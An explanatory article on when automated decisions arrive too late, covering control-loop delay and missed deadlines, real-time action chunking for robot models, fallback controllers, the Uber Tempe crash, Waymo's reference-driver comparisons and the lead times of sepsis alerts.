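A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares it with what the machine should be doing, sends a correction, and measures again. Delay can make the controller overcorrect, as a bather does in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so she turns up the heat. Nothing changes for several seconds, so she turns it up further, and then the water scalds her. She then turns it down too far for the same reason. If she felt each change at once, she would soon find a comfortable temperature.

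Engineers measure how far a correction lags behind the swing it should cancel as a phase lag, counting one full back-and-forth swing as 360 degrees. If the machine swings f times a second, a delay of τ seconds adds 360 × f × τ degrees of lag. Textbooks usually write this in radians as ω·τ, where ω = 2πf. When the total lag reaches 180 degrees, a correction that should oppose the swing arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the swing.

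Whether the swing then grows depends on the strength of the correction. Most controllers respond strongly to slow swings and weakly to fast ones. At the crossover frequency, a swing comes back around the loop at its original size. If the lag there reaches 180 degrees, each correction recreates the swing, and any further delay makes it grow. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at the crossover frequency before this happens. *Delay and delay margin*, a set of teaching notes on control, gives the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate:

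delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

A control loop that crosses over at 1 hertz, or one cycle a second, with a phase margin of 45 degrees becomes unstable when about 125 milliseconds of delay is added, because 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle. Many robot models are slower than this. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a latency of 321 milliseconds for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. That latency would add 116 degrees of lag to this loop, more than twice the margin.

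A controller that responds more forcefully usually tolerates less delay. In one exercise in the notes, making the response ten times stronger cuts the delay margin from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3. Engineers can often gain time by making the controller gentler, although it then takes longer to correct a disturbance. This works less well for machines that fall over without constant correction. Middleton and Miller proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (2007) that, for such machines, there is a limit to the delay any standard linear controller can tolerate, however well it is tuned.

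### One missed step, or several in a row

A digital controller works in steps, and each command usually has to be ready when the next step begins. If it isn't, the machine needs a fallback action, typically holding the last command or sending zero.

One missed deadline is often harmless because the machine hardly changes in a single step. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, studied a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by correcting it every 10 milliseconds. In their equations, once the pendulum starts to fall, its tilt grows by about 6 per cent per step. The next correction can easily reverse that, but after 20 steps without one, the tilt has tripled.

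In tests on a real pendulum, the controller was made to miss 20 deadlines in a row, with 500 runs for each fallback method. The score at each moment rose with how far the pendulum had strayed and how hard the motor was working. When the motor held its last command, the score peaked at 34 to 44 times its normal level, because the outdated command kept driving the pendulum away from upright. When the motor received zero, the peak was only about four times normal. In further trials, when the motor held its last command through 50 or 75 misses in a row, the pendulum did not always stay up.

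Vreman and colleagues also simulated 133 industrial processes that are stable without control, and found that holding the last command worked better than sending zero. The disturbances in those processes changed slowly, so the last command was still counteracting them. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback for the particular machine.

Consecutive deadline misses are common in practice. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, some of them engineers at the car supplier Bosch, explain in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (2020) that manufacturers often load processors to more than 80 per cent of capacity to save money. The manufacturers plan for average running times plus a safety margin, so a brief overload can cause many misses close together.

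### How many misses can a controller tolerate?

Engineers can limit how closely misses cluster by requiring at most m misses in any k consecutive steps. Suppose a controller runs 100 times a second and misses 60 of its 6,000 deadlines in a minute. The miss rate is 1 per cent whether it misses one deadline every second or misses 60 in a row during a 0.6-second stop. A limit of two misses in any 100 steps allows the first pattern and forbids the second. The notation "(m, k)" can refer to this kind of limit, but some papers use it to mean at least m deadlines met in any k steps.

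To check such a requirement, Maggio and colleagues describe each step with a matrix, a table of numbers that turns the machine's current state into its next one. Let H be the matrix for a step when the controller is on time and M the matrix for a miss. If there are never more than two misses in a row, every possible history is a sequence of the blocks H, HM and HMM, read from right to left. The joint spectral radius is the fastest average growth that any endless sequence of these blocks can produce. If it is below 1, every disturbance eventually dies out. No method can always calculate it exactly, but software can find an upper limit, and a limit below 1 proves stability.

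A stable machine may still behave badly. The pendulum stayed up after 20 missed deadlines even when its score rose more than thirtyfold. On a road or in an operating theatre, a machine may hit something before its swings die out. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how far a machine strays from the path it would have followed with no missed deadlines, and set a limit on that distance.

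They also argue that a missed deadline matters more during a critical manoeuvre than in steady motion. If a car on a straight road holds its last steering command for a fifth of a second, it keeps going straight. If it does so halfway through a swerve, it keeps turning when it should be straightening out. A rule that only counts misses treats these two cases alike. That is a serious weakness when the rule is applied to AI systems that slow down in complicated scenes, where a swerve is most likely.

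*Real-Time scheduling* (2015) points out that allowing a few missed deadlines can sometimes improve control. If none are allowed, every step has to be long enough for the slowest possible computation, so the controller runs less often and corrects disturbances later.

### A fast controller under a slow planner

One way to use a slow model is to let it choose the goal while a smaller, faster program moves the machine. The slow model might choose which cup to pick up, and the fast program would adjust the arm many times before the next choice arrives. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the part of a robot model that interprets the scene takes about 319 milliseconds, while the part that generates movements takes 4.6. In the 1-hertz loop above, the slow part would add 115 degrees of lag and the fast part less than 2. AgileThinker, discussed below with tests that run in real time, divides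 a language model's work in a similar way.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) applies this design to a humanoid robot. The robot turns a new image into a movement in 50 milliseconds, however large the slow model is. In simulation, its success rate was only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a robot that stopped to wait for the whole model, depending on the model's size.

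The fast part may still have an outdated goal. If someone moves the cup, a fast controller that follows only the old plan will reach smoothly for where the cup was. Black and colleagues add that the fast part must stay small, which limits what it can do, and that splitting the system requires its own training method. Fast computation also doesn't guarantee fast control. The 4.6 milliseconds reported in *Acting While Understanding* exclude communication. With another model, the same approach raised the server's output from 8.7 to 19.7 updates a second, but other delays still made steady control at 20 updates a second unreliable.

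### Planning several actions at once

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Because the model is slow, it outputs a batch of future actions at once, called an action chunk. Black and colleagues tested π0.5, whose chunks contain 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, enough for one second of movement.

The simplest way to use these chunks is to carry out half of one, stop, and wait for the next. To avoid the pause, the robot can start computing the next chunk while it is still moving. But if the computation takes six steps, the first six actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives. The new chunk may also follow a different path from the old one. If the old one takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two may send it into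 the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, joins the chunks in four steps:

1. The software estimates the coming delay from the longest of its recent delays.
2. It freezes the actions that the robot will carry out during that delay.
3. The model fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the frozen part, much as photo software fills in a missing piece of a picture.
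4. Where the old and new chunks overlap after the frozen part, the old plan still guides the new one, but less and less for later actions.

Researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The normal delay was about 120 milliseconds, and they also ran the tasks with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds. The tests took 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. With real-time chunking, the robot finished its tasks as quickly with the added delay as without it. When it stopped and waited between chunks, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged old and new chunks failed at both added delays because the arms swung violently enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

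The trial shows that a robot with a slow model can move smoothly, but it may still react slowly. Suppose the robot starts a new computation every 25 actions, and each computation takes 16 steps, roughly the delay in the slowest condition. If a hand enters the arm's path just after the camera takes its picture, the first action that can respond to it comes up to 41 steps later, or 0.82 seconds. That is nearly twice the time allowed in the braking example. The tasks in the trial involved little that moved by itself, and most let the robot try again after a mistake.

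The method can freeze at most half a chunk, which for π0.5 is 25 steps or half a second. Within that limit, it still depends on a good estimate of the delay. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the true delay is hard to estimate precisely because it fluctuates.

Later methods try to use newer information. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares real-time chunking with three of them in simulation. One trains the model on delayed examples, so it learns to continue from actions already under way. Another, VLASH, predicts where the robot itself will be when the new chunk starts. The third, A2C2, adds a small network that uses the latest image to correct each action before it is carried out. The table shows approximate success rates on a set of robot-arm tasks.

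| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk when it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training on delayed examples | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| Predicting the robot's own position (VLASH) | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| Correcting every action (A2C2) | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH row covers the versions trained for longer delays. Its results are too favourable because in this test the method received the robot's true future position instead of a prediction. *EagleVLA* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that knowing where the robot will be does not reveal what has changed around it. A2C2's success supports this objection, since A2C2 is the only one of these methods that uses a new image for every action.

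Real-time chunking did much worse here than on the real robot, where it lost nothing at 16 steps. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither result shows how it would perform on another machine. A robot maker would have to repeat the test with its own delays. For one widely used model, Agouzoul estimates a delay of about 53 milliseconds on a computer inside the robot and 273 milliseconds through a slow cloud service over 4G.

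*RAVEL* (2026) shortens the wait in another way. The model keeps a moving queue of future actions instead of computing each chunk from scratch. It refines the queued actions a little at every step, so the next ones are nearly finished when the robot needs them.

### Answers that are usable whenever they stop

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer, which improves the longer it runs. A neural network normally gives no answer until it finishes, but splitting it into stages so that urgent work can interrupt it can also let it answer early. *Taming Algorithmic Priority Inversion in Mission-Critical Perception Pipelines* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) splits an image-recognition network into four stages, each able to give its own answer. The first stage always runs, and the others run only if there is time.

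Their system also measures the distance to each object with a laser scanner, cuts each object out of the camera image, and runs the ones the car would reach soonest through the network first. On recorded driving video, this almost eliminated missed deadlines on a small embedded computer and improved the average quality of the answers.

The first stage still has to finish in time, and its answer is the least accurate. A language model may have no answer halfway through its reasoning, so designers can instead send the request to a fast and a slow mode at once.

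Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, apply a similar idea to a vehicle that has to confirm that its path is clear. It runs several detectors one after another until the chance that all of them are wrong is low enough. Their example has three:

| Detector | Running time | Chance of error, at worst | Chance of error, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
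| A | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose a vehicle's detectors must have a combined chance of error of no more than 1 in 100 million. Running detector A and then B usually achieves this by time 5. In the worst case, they reach only 1 in 10 million, and the vehicle must also run C, which finishes at time 9. If the deadline is 8, the vehicle must instead run A and C, which always reach the target by time 6 but are usually slower than A and B. This calculation multiplies the detectors' chances of error. That is valid only if the detectors fail independently, which isn't true of two cameras facing the same low sun.

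### Slowing the machine down

Sometimes the machine can wait for the model, as when a robot arm pauses between chunks or a car slows down in fog. Halving the crossover frequency of the 1-hertz loop to 0.5 hertz doubles its delay margin to 250 milliseconds if the phase margin stays the same.

Pausing slows a robot by more than the time it spends waiting. In Black and colleagues' trial, the robot that stopped between chunks of actions took longer to complete its tasks even after they subtracted the pauses, partly because it made more mistakes. The pauses changed how the robot moved, so its movements no longer matched those in its training.

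Some machines can't pause at all. The arms in the trial could hold their position, but Black and colleagues also ran simulated tasks, such as throwing and balancing, in which the controller sets forces instead of positions and has no command for holding still. Gravity keeps acting on a falling pendulum or a walking robot while the model computes its answer.

### A simple controller that takes over

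When a complex controller may be late or wrong, engineers can add a simple one whose behaviour they have verified. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. The wider practice of checking a system as it runs and intervening when necessary is called runtime assurance. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody has fully verified, as long as the monitor and the simple controller work.

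The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still succeed, which may be well before the complex one has clearly failed. Suppose the simple controller can catch Vreman and colleagues' pendulum at any tilt up to 12 degrees. If it is falling and has reached 4 degrees, it will pass 12 degrees in about 0.2 seconds. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before then, even if the complex one would have answered a moment later.

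Baruah and colleagues include a takeover of this kind. If the system that checks the vehicle's path has not confirmed with enough certainty by the deadline that the path is clear, an emergency handler takes control and may stop the vehicle. They count this as a failure of the checking system, even though the vehicle is safe.

That is a sensible way to count, because a fallback that acts too often can become a hazard. Suppose the vehicle checks its path ten times a second and fails to reach certainty in one check out of 10,000. The handler would then take over about once every 17 minutes. This would be a nuisance on an empty factory floor, but on a motorway each sudden stop would put the drivers behind at risk. Robotaxis that pull over when they are unsure, discussed below under human review, raise the same problem on city streets.

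Some machines have no simple action that is safe for long. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot that cuts its motors can fall on someone beside it. The fallback for these machines has to be a controller that can keep them going until they can land or sit down. That controller must also be protected from the large model, which can delay other software on the same chip.

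## When is a self-driving car's correct decision too late?

A self-driving car's decision to brake is too late if the car no longer has room to stop and slowing down won't give anyone in its path time to move away. Braking can still make the impact less severe. It is harder to say when the car should have decided to brake, because that depends on what a good driver could have done in its place.

The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the car's speed and its software's outputs moment by moment.

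### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit, and the woman was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
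| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
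| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

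The employee had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Whether anyone can reliably take over at such short notice is discussed under human review below.

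### What was wrong and what was late

For the first 4.4 seconds, the software's answers were wrong. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Whenever its classification changed, the software also discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Even its plan to steer right would have taken the car in the direction she was walking.

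The prediction 1.2 seconds before impact was right about her path, though the software still classified her as a bicycle. It came too late partly because Uber had limited the software's braking. The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², and the deceleration could grow by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. That was about a second before the correct prediction. Police tests found that the car itself could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, if the brakes worked instantly, it could have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

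### What the suppressed second cost

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. It travelled nearly 19 of those metres during the one second in which the software suppressed its response. Its speed fell by 2.7 mph in that time, but only because it was already slowing for a planned turn.

The cost in speed depends on how hard the car would otherwise have braked. These estimates start the braking at 1.2 seconds and assume that the woman stays in the car's path:

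| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time | About 30 mph |
| Same maximum, but building up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| The car's full braking, applied instantly | Stops just short |

Under Uber's limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact energy by about 40 per cent. But even without the suppression, the software wouldn't have braked hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when hard braking would prevent a collision, not merely lessen one. As in the earlier example of the late brake command, the mistake is to treat an action as worthless once its deadline has passed.

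The woman was also moving, so slowing the car would have given her time to get out of its way. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo had been concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. In the simulation, the Volvo system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walking speed and direction, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

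Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided hitting the dummy or slowed considerably.

Correcting the wrong answers would have gained more time than removing the suppression. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. That version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test knowing what had happened, so the result doesn't show how the software would have handled an unfamiliar case.

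### Why a car might wait before braking

Uber suppressed braking because its software sometimes detected emergencies that didn't exist, and the car could have manoeuvred violently for no reason. Hard braking can hurt the people inside and cause a rear-end collision. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reported that it has injured test drivers at two robotaxi companies. Waiting gives the software newer sensor readings, which may show that a detection was a mistake, but the car keeps moving in the meantime.

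Suppose that p is the chance that the emergency is real, C is the harm from a needless hard stop, and H is the extra harm from waiting a moment longer if the emergency is real. Braking now does less expected harm than waiting when

p > C / (C + H)

If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and waiting would add 99 in a real emergency, the car should brake once the chance of a real emergency passes 1 per cent. When the hazard is still five seconds away, waiting might add only 0.1 units, so the car can wait until that chance reaches about 91 per cent. A car should therefore brake on less certainty as time runs out. Uber's rule did the opposite. It allowed gentle braking early on and imposed the one-second wait only when a collision was close enough to need hard braking.

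The car could also have taken a milder action while it checked. Uber's software gave no alarm when the suppression began, although an unnecessary alarm does less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop. Braking at 3 m/s² during that second would have slowed the car by nearly 7 mph, and if the hazard had turned out not to be real, the passengers would have felt only a moderate slowdown.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in experimental software, which will inevitably make errors. It objected to combining the suppression with a rule against braking when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber later dropped both and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in needless hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs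 at 45 mph, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it has to brake hard.

### Soon enough compared with whom?

The NTSB judged the Tempe crash by what an attentive driver would have done. Such a driver might not have noticed the woman until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact, but would then have had time to stop. The NTSB assumed that the driver had to be braking fully by about 2 seconds before the impact. This is a cautious assumption, because the car could have stopped from somewhat closer.

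United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane. In situations without a more specific rule, the text reproduced by Lexploria requires these systems to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation includes two mathematical models of such a driver to help determine which collisions a system should be able to prevent.

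*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) put both models and a separate requirement for the automated system into a simulation. The Fuzzy Safety Model figures below come from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

| Model | Delay before braking | Strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
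| Competent and careful driver | 0.6 s | 7.59 m/s² |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² |

For the competent and careful driver, the delay starts when a collision is less than 2 seconds away at current speeds. After the delay, braking takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full strength. The Fuzzy Safety Model can also brake gently while the risk is still moderate, as a defensive driver would.

The choice of driver model can change whether a crash is judged avoidable. In Tempe, the regulation's competent and careful driver would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and, if the woman had stayed in the car's path, hit her at about 19 mph. The NTSB's attentive driver would have stopped. The regulation was not written for pedestrians crossing city streets, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on when the driver is assumed to start responding. The regulation's driver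 responds only when a collision is 2 seconds away, whereas the NTSB's can respond as soon as the woman comes into view.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company, criticise fixed reaction times. They argue that people react at different speeds depending on how a hazard develops, and that the right moment to start timing also varies. The starting point is clear when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, but not when a car drifts slowly out of its lane, because other drivers only gradually realise that something is wrong.

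Waymo's alternative is NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". It measures response time from the first surprising evidence of danger, such as the beginning of the drift. The modelled driver takes longer to respond when the evidence builds up more slowly. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo fits a straight line to this relationship using data on real drivers who were watching the road. Waymo can make the test stricter by giving the modelled driver a faster response.

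Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 dangerous situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the NIEON driver model prevented 10. They say that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON, so this is a demanding comparison. But the difference was only two crashes, and Waymo designed both the software and the driver model.

### A fast reaction near a school

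A crash in 2026 showed a limit of this comparison. On 23 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a stopped SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Assuming both braked at 7 m/s², the car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have.

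That is a good reaction, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph. Waymo did not name the model it used. In their study, Scanlon and colleagues started the NIEON driver at whatever speed Waymo's software had chosen, because they wanted to test only the response to danger. If Waymo used NIEON the same way here, the comparison could not show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

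According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. By the braking formula, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. The car was within the limit, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published these preliminary findings in March. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and double-parked vehicles around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A faster reaction would not show that the car had been driving cautiously enough for those conditions.

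Waymo has since introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which could help. Waymo (2026) says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into danger, as well as how the driver reacts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The simulated driver keeps predicting what other road users might do, and accumulates surprise as events differ from what it expected. Once the surprise passes a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan. It also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

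The researchers adjusted their model of driver behaviour by hand to match how humans respond in two kinds of conflict: a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car failed to give way at a junction. The model closely reproduced human responses, including when drivers reacted and whether they braked or swerved. All three conflicts were with other vehicles, so these tests don't show how well the model predicts what a careful driver would do on a street full of children.

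## When is a clinical alert too late to help?

A clinical alert is too late when staff have already recognised the illness, or when nobody can act on it in time to prevent harm. Most studies of such alerts measure only whether the software flagged the patients who turned out to be ill. By that standard, an alert about a patient already receiving treatment counts as a success.

The best-studied case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. The value of an alert therefore falls gradually, with no sharp limit like the 0.45 seconds in the braking example, and it falls faster for some patients than for others.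 *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), which covered 34,087 patients, found that for many people with suspected sepsis, giving antibiotics within the time limits in international guidelines may not improve short-term survival. Many of them turned out not to have sepsis.

Much of the evidence concerns a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it raises an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than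 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### Recognising the treatment instead of the illness

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model's inputs come from the patient's record, so the order raises the patient's risk score. Some hours later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, and the model appears to have predicted it. Researchers call this label leakage. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was especially prone to it because antibiotics were among its inputs.

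*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It evaluated the first version three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

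| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is. In 85 per cent of the septic patients, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. So for most patients, a model could raise its alert before "onset" but after doctors had already ordered tests or treatment.

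Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that had no access to current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the time patients met the definition to the first sign of treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

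Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, because a reminder about a patient whom somebody already suspects of having the condition may still speed up care. But a hospital that buys the model for early warning isn't getting what it paid for.

Developers can avoid some of the problem by testing a model only on patients whom nobody is treating yet. In *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested a model at a St. Louis hospital and left out patients who had recently had cultures taken or received antibiotics. The model flagged 70 per cent of the remaining septic patients, which shows that a model can predict sepsis before doctors begin treating it, though only 11 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

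### What is lead time counted from?

Lead time is the time between an alert and a stated later event. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test at 11:00, the software raises an alert at 12:00, a nurse gives antibiotics at 13:00, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 15:00. The alert came three hours before onset and one hour before antibiotics, but an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis. A company could truthfully advertise a three-hour lead time for an alert that gave the staff no new information.

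The time of onset also depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians, then compared its lead time under three common definitions of onset.

| Definition | Main use | What marks onset | Cases | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.4 hours |
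| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 4.5 hours |

The longest lead time is more than three times the shortest, so two hospitals that report lead times under different definitions can't compare them.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the second version depended on clinicians' actions. When they discarded every score that came after an order for cultures or antibiotics, performance under Sepsis-3 did not fall. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their Sepsis-3 clock already stopped at the first culture or antibiotic, leaving little to discard. Lactate tests do not stop that clock, and when the researchers kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far better than guessing. A second measure,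 which depends more on how many alerts are correct, improved. The lactate check is more informative because lactate was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of septic patients in Michigan.

Lead time measured only to the onset of sepsis can also understate how much time an alert could have saved. Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, tested the SepsisFinder model on hospital records in Stockholm. At one setting, its median alert came 2 hours before onset but 5.5 hours before the patient received antibiotics.

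A better reference event might be the time treatment should have started. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before sepsis onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. By that measure, an alert 3 hours before onset is 4 hours late. But the cases were chosen because they involved sepsis, and the clinicians might have waited longer on a busy ward.

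### How early are Epic's alerts?

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. The study covered all 145,885 adult visits in 2023, of which 5,433 involved sepsis. Among septic patients who had an alert, the median lead time before onset was 0 minutes, and half were alerted after sepsis had begun.

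The study reported that the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, meaning that sepsis began no more than six hours after the alert. Even that figure is generous, because it comes from dividing the 550 patients caught in the window by 3,730, which omits another 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the window. If those patients count as misses, the share is 10 per cent.

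The second version outperformed the first at every site in Wong and colleagues' study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They took the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis. Using scores from before that moment, the second version's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90, only slightly lower than when using scores from before sepsis onset.

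To compare lead times, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60 per cent of septic patients before onset. The last column below is that 60 per cent multiplied by the share of cases left after an exclusion explained under the table.

| Health system | Median lead time before onset | Median lead time before clinicians' first order | Sepsis cases excluded | All sepsis cases flagged before onset |
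|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 h | 7.1 h | 30% | about 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 h | 3.4 h | 15% | about 51% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 4.2 h | 3.2 h | 20% | about 48% |
| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 1.9 h | 1.4 h | 10% | about 54% |

Epic advises against using the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. The model has no reliable answer for these patients by the deadline, so a hospital that wants to know how many people the system protects should count them as misses. The lead times cover only patients the model flagged in time, so they also leave out the 40 per cent of remaining cases that it didn't.

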